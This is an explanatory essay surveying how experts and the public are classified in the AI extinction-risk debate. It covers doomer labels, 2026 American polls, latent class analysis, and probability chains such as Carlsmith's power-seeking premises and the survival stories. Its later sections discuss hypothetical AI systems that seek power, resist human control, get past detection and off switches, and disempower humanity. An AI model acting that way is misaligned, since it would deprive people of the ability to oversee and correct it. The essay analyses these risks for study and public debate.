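Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts don't fit neatly into one doctrine. They consider Yudkowsky, LeCun and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicts a race for dominance, to be clear cases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears under all three doctrines: under dominance for his writing on staying ahead of China, under extinction for an estimate of 10 to 25%, and under replacement for an essay in which AI automates most jobs without overturning the existing order. Even the estimate fits awkwardly, because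 they list it among estimates of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but Amodei's figure includes deliberate misuse.

The name "extinction doctrine" also covers futures in which humanity survives, such as the collapse of civilisation or permanent subjugation. Amadori and colleagues defend the name by saying that extinction is the most common prediction in the group and that the other outcomes are about as grave and irreversible. Nesov says many people might live contentedly under AI management, and such people would not agree that it is about as grave as extinction.

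The paper's most misleading step is to present the 2023 statement on extinction risk as a reflection of this doctrine. The doctrine's central claim is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, but the statement doesn't predict this. Schneier (2023), a security expert, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the same week he signed the statement, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He thought the risk was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, which he regards as worth taking seriously but not as a reason to panic. Treating every signatory as an adherent therefore includes people who reject the doctrine. Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the other two work for Conjecture, Leahy's company. Counting all the signatories makes their side look larger and more united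 than it is.

### Sorting by which danger comes first

Some well-known critics of AI companies also criticize the extinction argument, which confuses people who expect the debate to have two sides. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 forum post, proposes three sides. "Doomers" fear that AI will end the world. "Boosters" fear that panic and overregulation will stop AI from saving the world. "Realists" care most about what powerful people will do to everyone else with AI.

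The post's main example is a public debate that year on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments were hard to combine. LeCun, a booster, spoke of AI's vast potential and treated the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell, a realist, doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term and wanted people to focus on lost jobs and disinformation.

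A different question would have produced different teams. If they had debated whether overregulation is a bigger threat than underregulation, doomers and realists would have sided against the boosters. If the question had been whether AGI is likely within five years, doomers and boosters would have sided against the realists, many of whom consider the technology overhyped. According to the post, realists would probably support the European Union's AI Act because it at least addresses problems such as invasion of privacy, while boosters would oppose it for stifling innovation and doomers would oppose it for missing the main risk. An onlooker may mistake these shifts for alliances of convenience, even though each group's views stay the same.

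The realists disagree about which powerful people to worry about. Timnit Gebru and Kate Crawford, who study AI's social effects, worry about those who run large technology companies. Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind, who write about national security and politics, worry about America's foreign enemies, notably China. People who fear China may want to strengthen the same companies that others may want to rein in. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, separates these two concerns by dividing the debate into doomsayers; reformers, who oppose present harms such as racist policing and sexist hiring software; and warriors, who see AI as a matter of national security.

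Realists do not necessarily distrust technology companies. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with Richards and Lajoie. They argue that focusing on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with AI's disruptive effects today.

Readers of the 2023 post pointed out other misfits. Bengio, who argued the doomers' case on stage, worries about both extinction and concentrated power. The heads of the leading laboratories do not fit the scheme either, since they say that AI might destroy humanity but that they should build it anyway because it could do so much good. One reader complained that the label "realist" assumes the realists are right, and suggested "mundane-ist" instead. The post's author conceded that the scheme classifies positions better than it classifies people, and mentioned an interview in which Mitchell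 accepted that existential risk was possible but considered it a lower priority than other problems.

Critics focused on present harms have also drawn up classifications that flatter their own side. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, Internet of Bugs lists accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and skeptics, identifies as a skeptic, and describes the skeptics' argument as pretty straightforward. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers about present harms.

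### People the schemes misplace

Researchers who study the general public can derive their classes statistically, by finding which survey answers go together. The schemes for experts are based on the judgement of one or a few writers, so they are worth testing on people who don't fit an obvious type.

Suppose Priya and Jonas both put the probability of extinction this century at 20%. Priya wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence because she thinks it would cut the risk to 5%. Jonas thinks a halt would raise the risk to 30%, because careful companies would obey while reckless ones carried on in secret, and because researchers need advanced systems to learn how to align them. Their 20% is an estimate of the risk on the world's current course. The policies they support depend on how much they expect each policy to change that risk, which P(doom) doesn't measure.

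Englander would call both of them worriers. He notes that worriers' proposals often contradict one another, and that some worriers favour pushing ahead with AGI research. One of his readers had never come across a worrier who favoured this. Other readers suggested OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a fair number of people at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic.

The psychologist Gary Marcus is hard to classify for a different reason. The 2023 post lists him as a realist, and in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he blames doomers for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. Yet he is "fully with the doomers" in wanting to prepare, and he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety because even 10 to 20 years is not a long time. He also doesn't think concern requires a precise number. Probably nobody can state the probability of a biological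 catastrophe precisely, he argues, but no one concludes that we needn't worry about it. Bensinger's bands don't accommodate someone who reasons this way. Marcus is arguably a doomer in the broadest sense of the word, though he rejects it.

Some people expect AI to replace humanity and don't mind. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has spent time among AI developers, described one of them in an interview that Qureshi wrote up. He called humans monkeys, thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more, and worried that humans might remain in charge. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories, though she says it makes progress on policy and safety very hard. If such a person put the chance of extinction at 90%, Bensinger would call him grim, like Yudkowsky, and Amadori and colleagues would have to place him in the extinction doctrine. Englander would count him a dismisser, which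 is closer to his attitude but groups him with people who ignore the risk because they think it imaginary, and they behave very differently from someone who would help to bring extinction about.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | People it wrongly puts together |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers, worriers, dismissers | Probability and the reasons for it; for dismissers, policy | Worriers at 0.1% and at 90%; dismissers who think AI harmless and those who welcome its rule |
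| Three senses of "doomer" | Probability, and whether prevention is worthwhile | In the broadest sense, a company head building AGI and an activist who wants it banned |
| Fractionalist, wary, alarmed, grim | Probability alone | Priya, who wants a halt, and Jonas, who opposes one |
| Tractable, serious, severe, near-certain | Difficulty of control | Ana at 15% and Carl at 3% |
| Dominance, extinction, replacement | Expected outcome | Under "replacement", those who expect mass unemployment and those who expect plentiful work |
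| Doomers, realists, boosters | Which danger comes first | Realists who fear American technology companies and realists who fear China |

### The dispute over the word "doomer"

LessWrong user Ruby argues against the word "doomer" in *Some reasons to not say doomer*. In Ruby's view, people should base their opinions about AI on evidence and drop them when the evidence changes, but a label turns an opinion into an identity, which people find hard to argue about productively. Pessimists and their critics already form clusters because most people pick up opinions from those around them, and naming the clusters makes it easier for each to treat the other as an enemy tribe. Ruby adds that "doomer" comes mostly from outsiders and recalls "OK boomer", a phrase for mocking the old. The word is also unclear. Ruby had taken it to mean someone with a P(doom) above roughly 80%, but asked a few people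 at a party and found that they understood it differently.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sorts experts by whether they see AI as a tool or an agent, but treats the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" as tribal name-calling. Both sides use insulting labels, and a commenter on Ruby's post recalled an online quarrel over the phrase "AI risk deniers".

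The word "doomer" also ties a belief to a policy. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, uses it for a coalition that wants to slow AI development through regulation. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review with people including Hinton and Bengio, uses it for a community of researchers and policy experts who think AI could become dangerously good. Jonas belongs to the second group but not the first. Hinton found a 10% risk within a decade not unreasonable, which is far below the 95% that Englander associates with doomers. Showing that nobody can justify 95% therefore doesn't refute Hinton, though a headline about "doomers" may leave readers thinking it does.

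Politicians and their advisers have reasons to keep the meaning of "doomer" broad. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Sacks had recently launched a super PAC (a political fund) devoted to AI. By using this phrase, he implies that an organised campaign caused the public's unease, without having to say which fears are unfounded.

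Landau-Taylor makes the best case for keeping the word "doomer", although he criticizes the people it describes. They first called themselves advocates of "AI safety", until groups with smaller concerns than extinction took up that name. They switched to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody else could appropriate but which failed to catch on. The coalition still hasn't agreed on a name, so Landau-Taylor says he regrets being rude but knows of no other short name that people understand. Some of the people it describes have adopted "doomer" for the same reason. WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* uses it as shorthand for people who want to slow AI development.

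Ruby's suggested replacement, "AI pessimist", is ambiguous because it also fits Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are deeply pessimistic about AI but scornful of the extinction argument. "Optimist" is no clearer, since it could describe someone who thinks a treaty will prevent superintelligence or someone who looks forward to AI replacing us. Ruby also suggests saying what one means, for example "people who assign 80+% to Doom". Ruby accepts that this takes longer, but thinks the extra length may help by discouraging people from discussing each other when they should be discussing arguments.

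Landau-Taylor's defence of the label works for an organised movement with funders, lobbyists and a shared aim, because a movement needs a name and its opponents will choose one if it doesn't. The defence doesn't work for individuals who merely think the risk is real. If someone calls Schneier, Bengio and Yudkowsky doomers, a listener learns that all three have expressed concern about AI, but not that Schneier rejects the prediction of extinction and Yudkowsky is close to certain of it.

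## How much of the public is concerned, and how strongly

Polls can't classify people as finely as the schemes for experts, but they can measure how many people hold a view. In 2026 polls, between 27% and 73% of Americans expressed some belief in or concern about a threat from AI to human survival. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions. Results vary less for strong views. In September and October, 33% to 38% of American adults chose one of the stronger answers offered, such as "high risk" or "very concerned".

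### American polls in 2026

The polling company YouGov (2026) asked the simplest version of the question in the spring, before the public alarm of September. At the start of the summer, the online magazine The Argument asked registered voters how likely extinction was, and Jain (2026) reports the result in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In mid-September, when warnings from Coxon and others were in the news, the research firm Public First ran a poll for Politico that let people grade the risk. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes that poll.

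Two more polls followed within a month. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the highest total of the year, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the size and dates of its sample. In October, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked about extinction alongside other risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the figures.

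| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Their concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat, 22% not very, 16% not at all, 18% not sure |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
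| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Their concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

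Extinction was the least feared of the dangers in the ABC poll. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing economic inequality (54%).

Some of the people who fear for human survival are worried about what other people will do with AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans fear that AI will escape human control.

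### Why the totals differ

Some polls measured how worried people were, and others measured how likely or how great they thought the risk was. The results can differ widely. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about one. Perhaps some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it. For AI the two figures were almost equal, with 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% at least somewhat concerned, though these weren't necessarily the same people.

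In 2026, YouGov found that 45% of respondents were concerned, while Quinnipiac found 73%. Quinnipiac's question was broader, because a potential threat to human survival need not end the human race. In the YouGov poll, 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to about 55% (45/82), which narrows the 28-point gap by 10 points. The rest could come from the wording or from six months of news, but we can't tell from these two polls how much each contributed.

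Politico's majority depends on counting its middle option. In its sample, 37% called extinction almost certain or the risk significant, and another 26% called the risk moderate, for a total of 63%. A middle option attracts people who have never thought about the matter, because it commits them to very little. It also attracts people who assign very different probabilities to extinction. One person might call a 3% chance a moderate risk because of what is at stake, and another might use the same word for 40%. The ABC poll's 33% for "high risk" is close to Politico's 37%, so the headlines "most Americans see a risk" and "only a third see a high risk" could both describe the same public.

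Politico's 17% for "almost certain" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that about one American adult in six is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, although no more than about one in twenty AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a figure above 70%. Some of the 17% may have meant it literally, and others may have picked the strongest answer to show that they were frightened. A question that asks for a number would help. In earlier American research by the organisation Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. The public seems to include many people who think the risk is tiny and many who think it is far greater than most researchers do.

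Naming AI may itself raise concern, because a named cause gives people something to picture. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned, 14% of them very. When it asked about AI a month later, 45% were concerned, 18% of them very. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology", and the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The 4-point difference could be chance, but YouGov found a larger discrepancy of the same kind in April 2023. When the question gave no cause for the end of the human race, 43% were concerned, compared with 66% when it named nuclear weapons.

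Other changes of wording made little difference. Earlier in April 2023, a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults had asked about AI after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained that this primed people to be afraid. In the second poll, YouGov moved the question, added the eight other causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

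### Changes since 2023, and other countries

YouGov's question about AI is the best guide to change over time because its wording has stayed nearly the same. The share of adults who were concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in a November poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). It fell to 36% at the end of 2024, in a poll of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs reports, and was back at 45% in spring 2026. The public was then about as concerned as it had been three years earlier, despite rapid progress in AI. These polls were taken before the September warnings, so they don't reflect any effect the warnings had.

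General unease has grown more steadily. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports rising concern about AI in daily life and about job loss. Young adults were already the most worried about extinction in April 2023, when 60% of people under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. This was partly because young people were more concerned about extinction in general, although they were no more worried than older people about nuclear weapons or world war.

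There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it comes from different questions. YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick the three most likely. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% included robots or AI, and 53% to 65% included nuclear war. This doesn't show that Europeans are less concerned about AI than Americans, because many Americans who were concerned about AI would also have left it out of a list of three. In the American poll of April 2023, AI ranked fifth of nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

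### Liberals and conservatives

American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, at 42% and 45%. By 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Other 2026 polls found a gap in the same direction, but its size varied. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap on a question that didn't mention extinction, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

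The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks Politico's answers down further. Among both Harris voters and Trump voters, 17% thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain. Similar shares chose "moderate", at 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters. Nearly all of the difference was at "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

Liberal values alone can't explain why people fear extinction by AI, because in 2023 liberals were, if anything, slightly less concerned than conservatives. One possible reason for the shift since then is Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax and opposes slowing its development. Liberals who distrust him may have become readier to believe the warnings. Another is that liberals find the people giving the warnings more believable than conservatives do. In message testing by the consultancy Engagious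 (2026), an appeal to warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. However, a consultancy's test of campaign messages is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

YouGov's figures can't establish any of these causes. Its polls compare two groups at two dates, and people can move between the groups. If frightened people had started to call themselves liberals, concern among liberals would have risen without anyone becoming more afraid. Such switching is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because for every 100 liberals in 2023 it would take about 49 newcomers, all of them concerned, to raise the share from 42% to 61%. The figures also don't show how Trump affected conservative opinion. He may have had no effect, or he may have cancelled out a rise that the news would otherwise have caused. To find out, researchers could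 question the same people repeatedly, or run an experiment in which participants hear a warning from a randomly chosen public figure.

Politics also explains little about any one person's level of concern. In a study of Americans with data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. The study's full model explained only 8% of the variation in people's scores. The study covered many kinds of concern and came before the 2026 polls, so it doesn't contradict YouGov's trend. Even in YouGov's 2026 figures, more than four in ten conservatives were concerned about extinction, while about four in ten liberals were not concerned about it.

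### Four classes of opinion about AI

Latent class analysis is a statistical method for sorting the public into groups of people who tend to answer many questions in similar ways. The groups are called "latent" because researchers infer them from the answers rather than asking respondents which group they belong to.

The method assumes that each person belongs to one class, that each class has its own probability of giving each answer, and that within a class the answers to different questions are independent. With nine questions, the probability of a particular set of answers y₁ to y₉ is then

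P(y₁, …, y₉) = Σ π_c × P(y₁ | c) × … × P(y₉ | c),

where π_c is the share of the population in class c and the sum runs over all the classes. A computer searches for the class sizes and answer probabilities that make the real answers as likely as possible. Researchers repeat this for different numbers of classes and choose a number that fits the data well without needless complexity. Then they look at how each class tends to answer and give it a name.

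Suppose a survey has three questions and its respondents fall into two classes. The alarmed class is 40% of the population, and its members each have an 80% chance of answering "very concerned" to any question. The calm class is the other 60%, and its members each have a 10% chance. Someone who answers "very concerned" all three times is almost certainly in the alarmed class, because 0.4 × 0.8³ is about 0.205 while 0.6 × 0.1³ is 0.0006. Someone who gives that answer only once has about a 21% chance of being in the alarmed class. Each person therefore has a probability of belonging to each class, and the class sizes are estimates.

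Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied the method to nine questions about AI from a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults and found four classes: Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). The class names resemble the camps into which Englander sorts experts. The share in Extreme Alarm is also close to the third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction, but the two figures may not describe the same group.

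But the classes measure general unease about AI, not belief in extinction. Rafe and colleagues are civil engineers who wanted to know how attitudes to AI relate to concerns about road safety, and they introduce AI risk through worries about biased algorithms, privacy, lost jobs and false information. A person could be extremely alarmed about all of these and still think extinction is a fantasy. Research they review found that older people and conservatives tend to be more apprehensive about AI, whereas in polls about extinction, young people and, since 2023, liberals are more concerned. This is another reason to separate general unease from fear of extinction.

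In the study, the more concerned a class was about AI, the more serious its members thought local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving were. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that people's broad outlook on the world shapes how they see many dangers. Some people may also give strong answers to any question about danger. In either case, some of the concern about AI that polls record may have little to do with AI.

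### Why so few voters make it a priority

The Argument's poll, unusually, asked the same voters about belief and priority. While 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% held the belief but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% of voters both held it and ranked AI that highly. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 in 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). The figures are rounded, so the true gap may be somewhat larger or smaller, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

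Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". They could list only two concerns, and a voter who can't pay the rent may put prices and health care first. When people rate issues one at a time, they rate AI as important. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But such ratings don't make respondents choose between issues, so they can call everything important. More immediate problems explain why AI ranks low in general, but not why people who expected extinction ranked it hardly any higher than people who didn't, since both groups face those problems.

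This could be because voters think extinction is far off. A voter who thinks AI will probably end humanity in 300 years can consistently say that extinction is likely and still vote on inflation. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, answers did depend on the time span, with 18% saying the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51% within a thousand. But nobody has shown that the voters in The Argument's poll had the distant future in mind. To find out, a pollster would need to ask the same people when they expect extinction and what their priorities are.

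Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, think the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that overturning the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly the decision would hurt the Republicans. The comparison is limited because people can't vote in response to extinction after it happens, so a smaller disaster would have to make the danger feel real first.

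Some people may leave the issue out of their decisions because they feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film "Terminator", in which robots kill people, and said he could do nothing to control AI. Maria, the dentist, may feel the same. Voting offers little recourse, since 49% in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle AI. But most people don't think governments are helpless. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. So if helplessness is the explanation, people must feel it about their own influence.

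Shallow answers are probably a large part of the explanation. Some respondents may never have thought about extinction by AI before a pollster asked, and may form their answer on the spot. In April 2023 a quarter of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten had that level of concern about all nine causes on the list. Probably few of them act on their concern about aliens. An opinion formed in a few seconds would have little effect on how someone ranks issues, which matches The Argument's figures. YouGov's results have been steady over three years, but a large group of people answering on impulse can produce the same total every time even if individuals would change their answers from week to week. Even so, a shallow answer can be sincere, and these polls don't show how many of the 27% would keep their view after an hour's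 thought.

Issue rankings also only partly show how much priority people give an issue, because a person can support a policy without basing their vote on it. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. More people favoured a pause than called the risk significant or worse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not to stop it. Engagious tested six policies, including export controls on AI chips and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, and found that people supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

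## How differences over premises become differences in probability

Few people who answer a poll about extinction have worked out a probability step by step. Some writers on AI risk have, and their calculations show how two people can accept the same argument and still reach very different probabilities.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument for doom to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these premises is false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable those whose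 goals do. The paper calls these possibilities "survival stories", and humanity survives if any one of them comes true.

They look ahead a few thousand years, and their definition of destruction includes not only extinction but also a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world so dominated by AI that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Someone who agreed with them about everything would therefore give a lower probability for extinction by 2100 than they give for destruction.

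### Why each survival story is hard to believe

The case for scientific barriers is that present methods may stop producing progress. Critics such as Marcus doubt that larger language models will learn to plan, and developers may run short of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles might delay AI for decades, but the story holds only if they last for millennia. AI systems can also help improve AI, which could speed up research just as it becomes difficult. Even without superintelligence, a conflict with AI could destroy us if millions of systems about as capable as people ran much of the economy and the weapons.

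For a ban to work, governments must agree that AI could destroy humanity, give up large rewards, and trust their rivals to give them up too. The philosophers quote a 2024 interview as evidence that the first condition was missing. In it, Amodei said there was no emergency yet, just a line on a graph. The warnings of September 2026 have probably made that condition easier to meet, but if one country stops on its own, its rivals will still be racing. The philosophers think accidents could help bring about a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Chernobyl and Three Mile Island held back nuclear power. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and governments haven't imposed a general ban on its causes, and none of these accidents is old enough to show that a ban could last a thousand years.

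An AI system could have harmless goals without caring about people. It could care only about pure mathematics, as long as destroying humanity didn't help it pursue that goal. But companies want AI workers that advance their interests against competitors, so they will train systems to take sides in human conflicts. Almost any goal also gives a system reasons to compete with people for resources and to resist their control, though Thorstad doubts that this makes a takeover likely. Even if he is right about most systems, building one harmless superintelligence would not end the risk. If it left to explore space, its makers would have nothing to sell, so they would go back to work on a system that would stay.

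Detection and shutdown would require tools such as a lie detector for AI systems and an off switch that always works. Each depends on something fallible, such as a tired operator or a programmer who makes a mistake, and small risks add up over thousands of years. If the yearly chance of a fatal failure were 0.01%, the chance of at least one in 3,000 years would be about 26%. The yearly risk might not stay that low, because developers who found that their systems were safe would be tempted to build more powerful ones. AI could help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind sometimes, and humanity would have to survive each of those periods.

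One story can also keep another from coming true. The philosophers imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but a safety device stops it. Because this oversight works and nobody is hurt, nobody demands the ban that would have saved everyone. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity.

### The arithmetic of four failures

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of that is

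P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃),

where F₁ to F₄ are the failures of scientific barriers, a ban, harmless goals and detection, and the vertical bar means "given that". P(F₂ | F₁), for example, is the chance that humanity fails to ban the research in a world where science has not stopped it. Suppose that a person gives every story the same chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed.

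| Chance that each story fails | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 66% |

The person in the bottom row thinks each failure is three times as likely as the person in the top row does, but her probability of doom is 81 times as high, because 3⁴ is 81. The people at 0.5 and 0.7 might not seriously disagree about any single story, yet the second person's probability of doom is almost four times the first's.

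Cappelen and colleagues don't commit themselves to a single estimate. They invent several characters instead. A strong optimist gives each story a 90% chance of success and so puts doom at 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each story 10% arrives at 66%. An "alignment fan" with most faith in harmless goals gets 21.6%, and someone who pins more hope on a ban gets 47.9%. A hesitant pessimist, who thinks each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance, would have a range of about 32 to 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower end, which is the result for a 30% chance.)

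The philosophers conclude that the probability of doom is significant, "say at least 5%", and point out that a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who is 80% sure that science or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful still accepts a 20% chance that it will become so. To keep the probability of doom below 5%, this person must also be more than 75% sure that harmless goals or detection would then save humanity.

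That argument is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that people can withhold power from capable systems, might well be 95% sure that oversight would work, and then the total would be 1%. The philosophers give reasons to doubt every survival story, but those reasons alone don't determine how improbable each story is. Their 5% is a judgement about how strong the reasons are, and readers of the same paper can judge differently.

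### Six premises and five stages

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into more premises. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy and considered only catastrophes that happen by 2070 and result from AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended. These systems make plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask 21 superforecasters how likely the same premises were. Each figure below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

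| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
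| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument, where their three figures multiply to 42% and his to 21%. They were much less worried about what would happen once unsafe systems were easier to build than safe ones. Their last three figures multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. Carlsmith thought a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would mean things were already "looking dire". The superforecasters thought humanity would almost certainly recover from such damage. The gap on the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, may come partly from different values rather than different forecasts.

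Carlsmith warned readers to treat his numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022, that estimate had risen above 10%.

A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejected its near-certainty of doom and reached a lower figure by a similar method. The blogger listed five things that could prevent doom and estimated how likely each was to work if the others failed.

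| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Doom still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The reviewer first gave the last item 30%, then lowered it after learning that an advanced system could probably run on a personal computer. This change raised the total from about 2.3% to 2.6%. That total covers only misaligned AI, and the reviewer added perhaps another 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI in other ways. The reviewer called the 2.6% insanely high and agrees with MacAskill that the world should be taking many precautions at once.

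### The objection to long chains

The reviewer argued against near-certainty on the grounds that doom requires several controversial steps and that uncertainty about each of them compounds. Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that people who have read about overconfidence hesitate to give any step a very high probability, which lets them make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If no step can be given a probability above 90%, an event with ten steps can have a probability of at most 35%, and one with twenty steps at most 12%.

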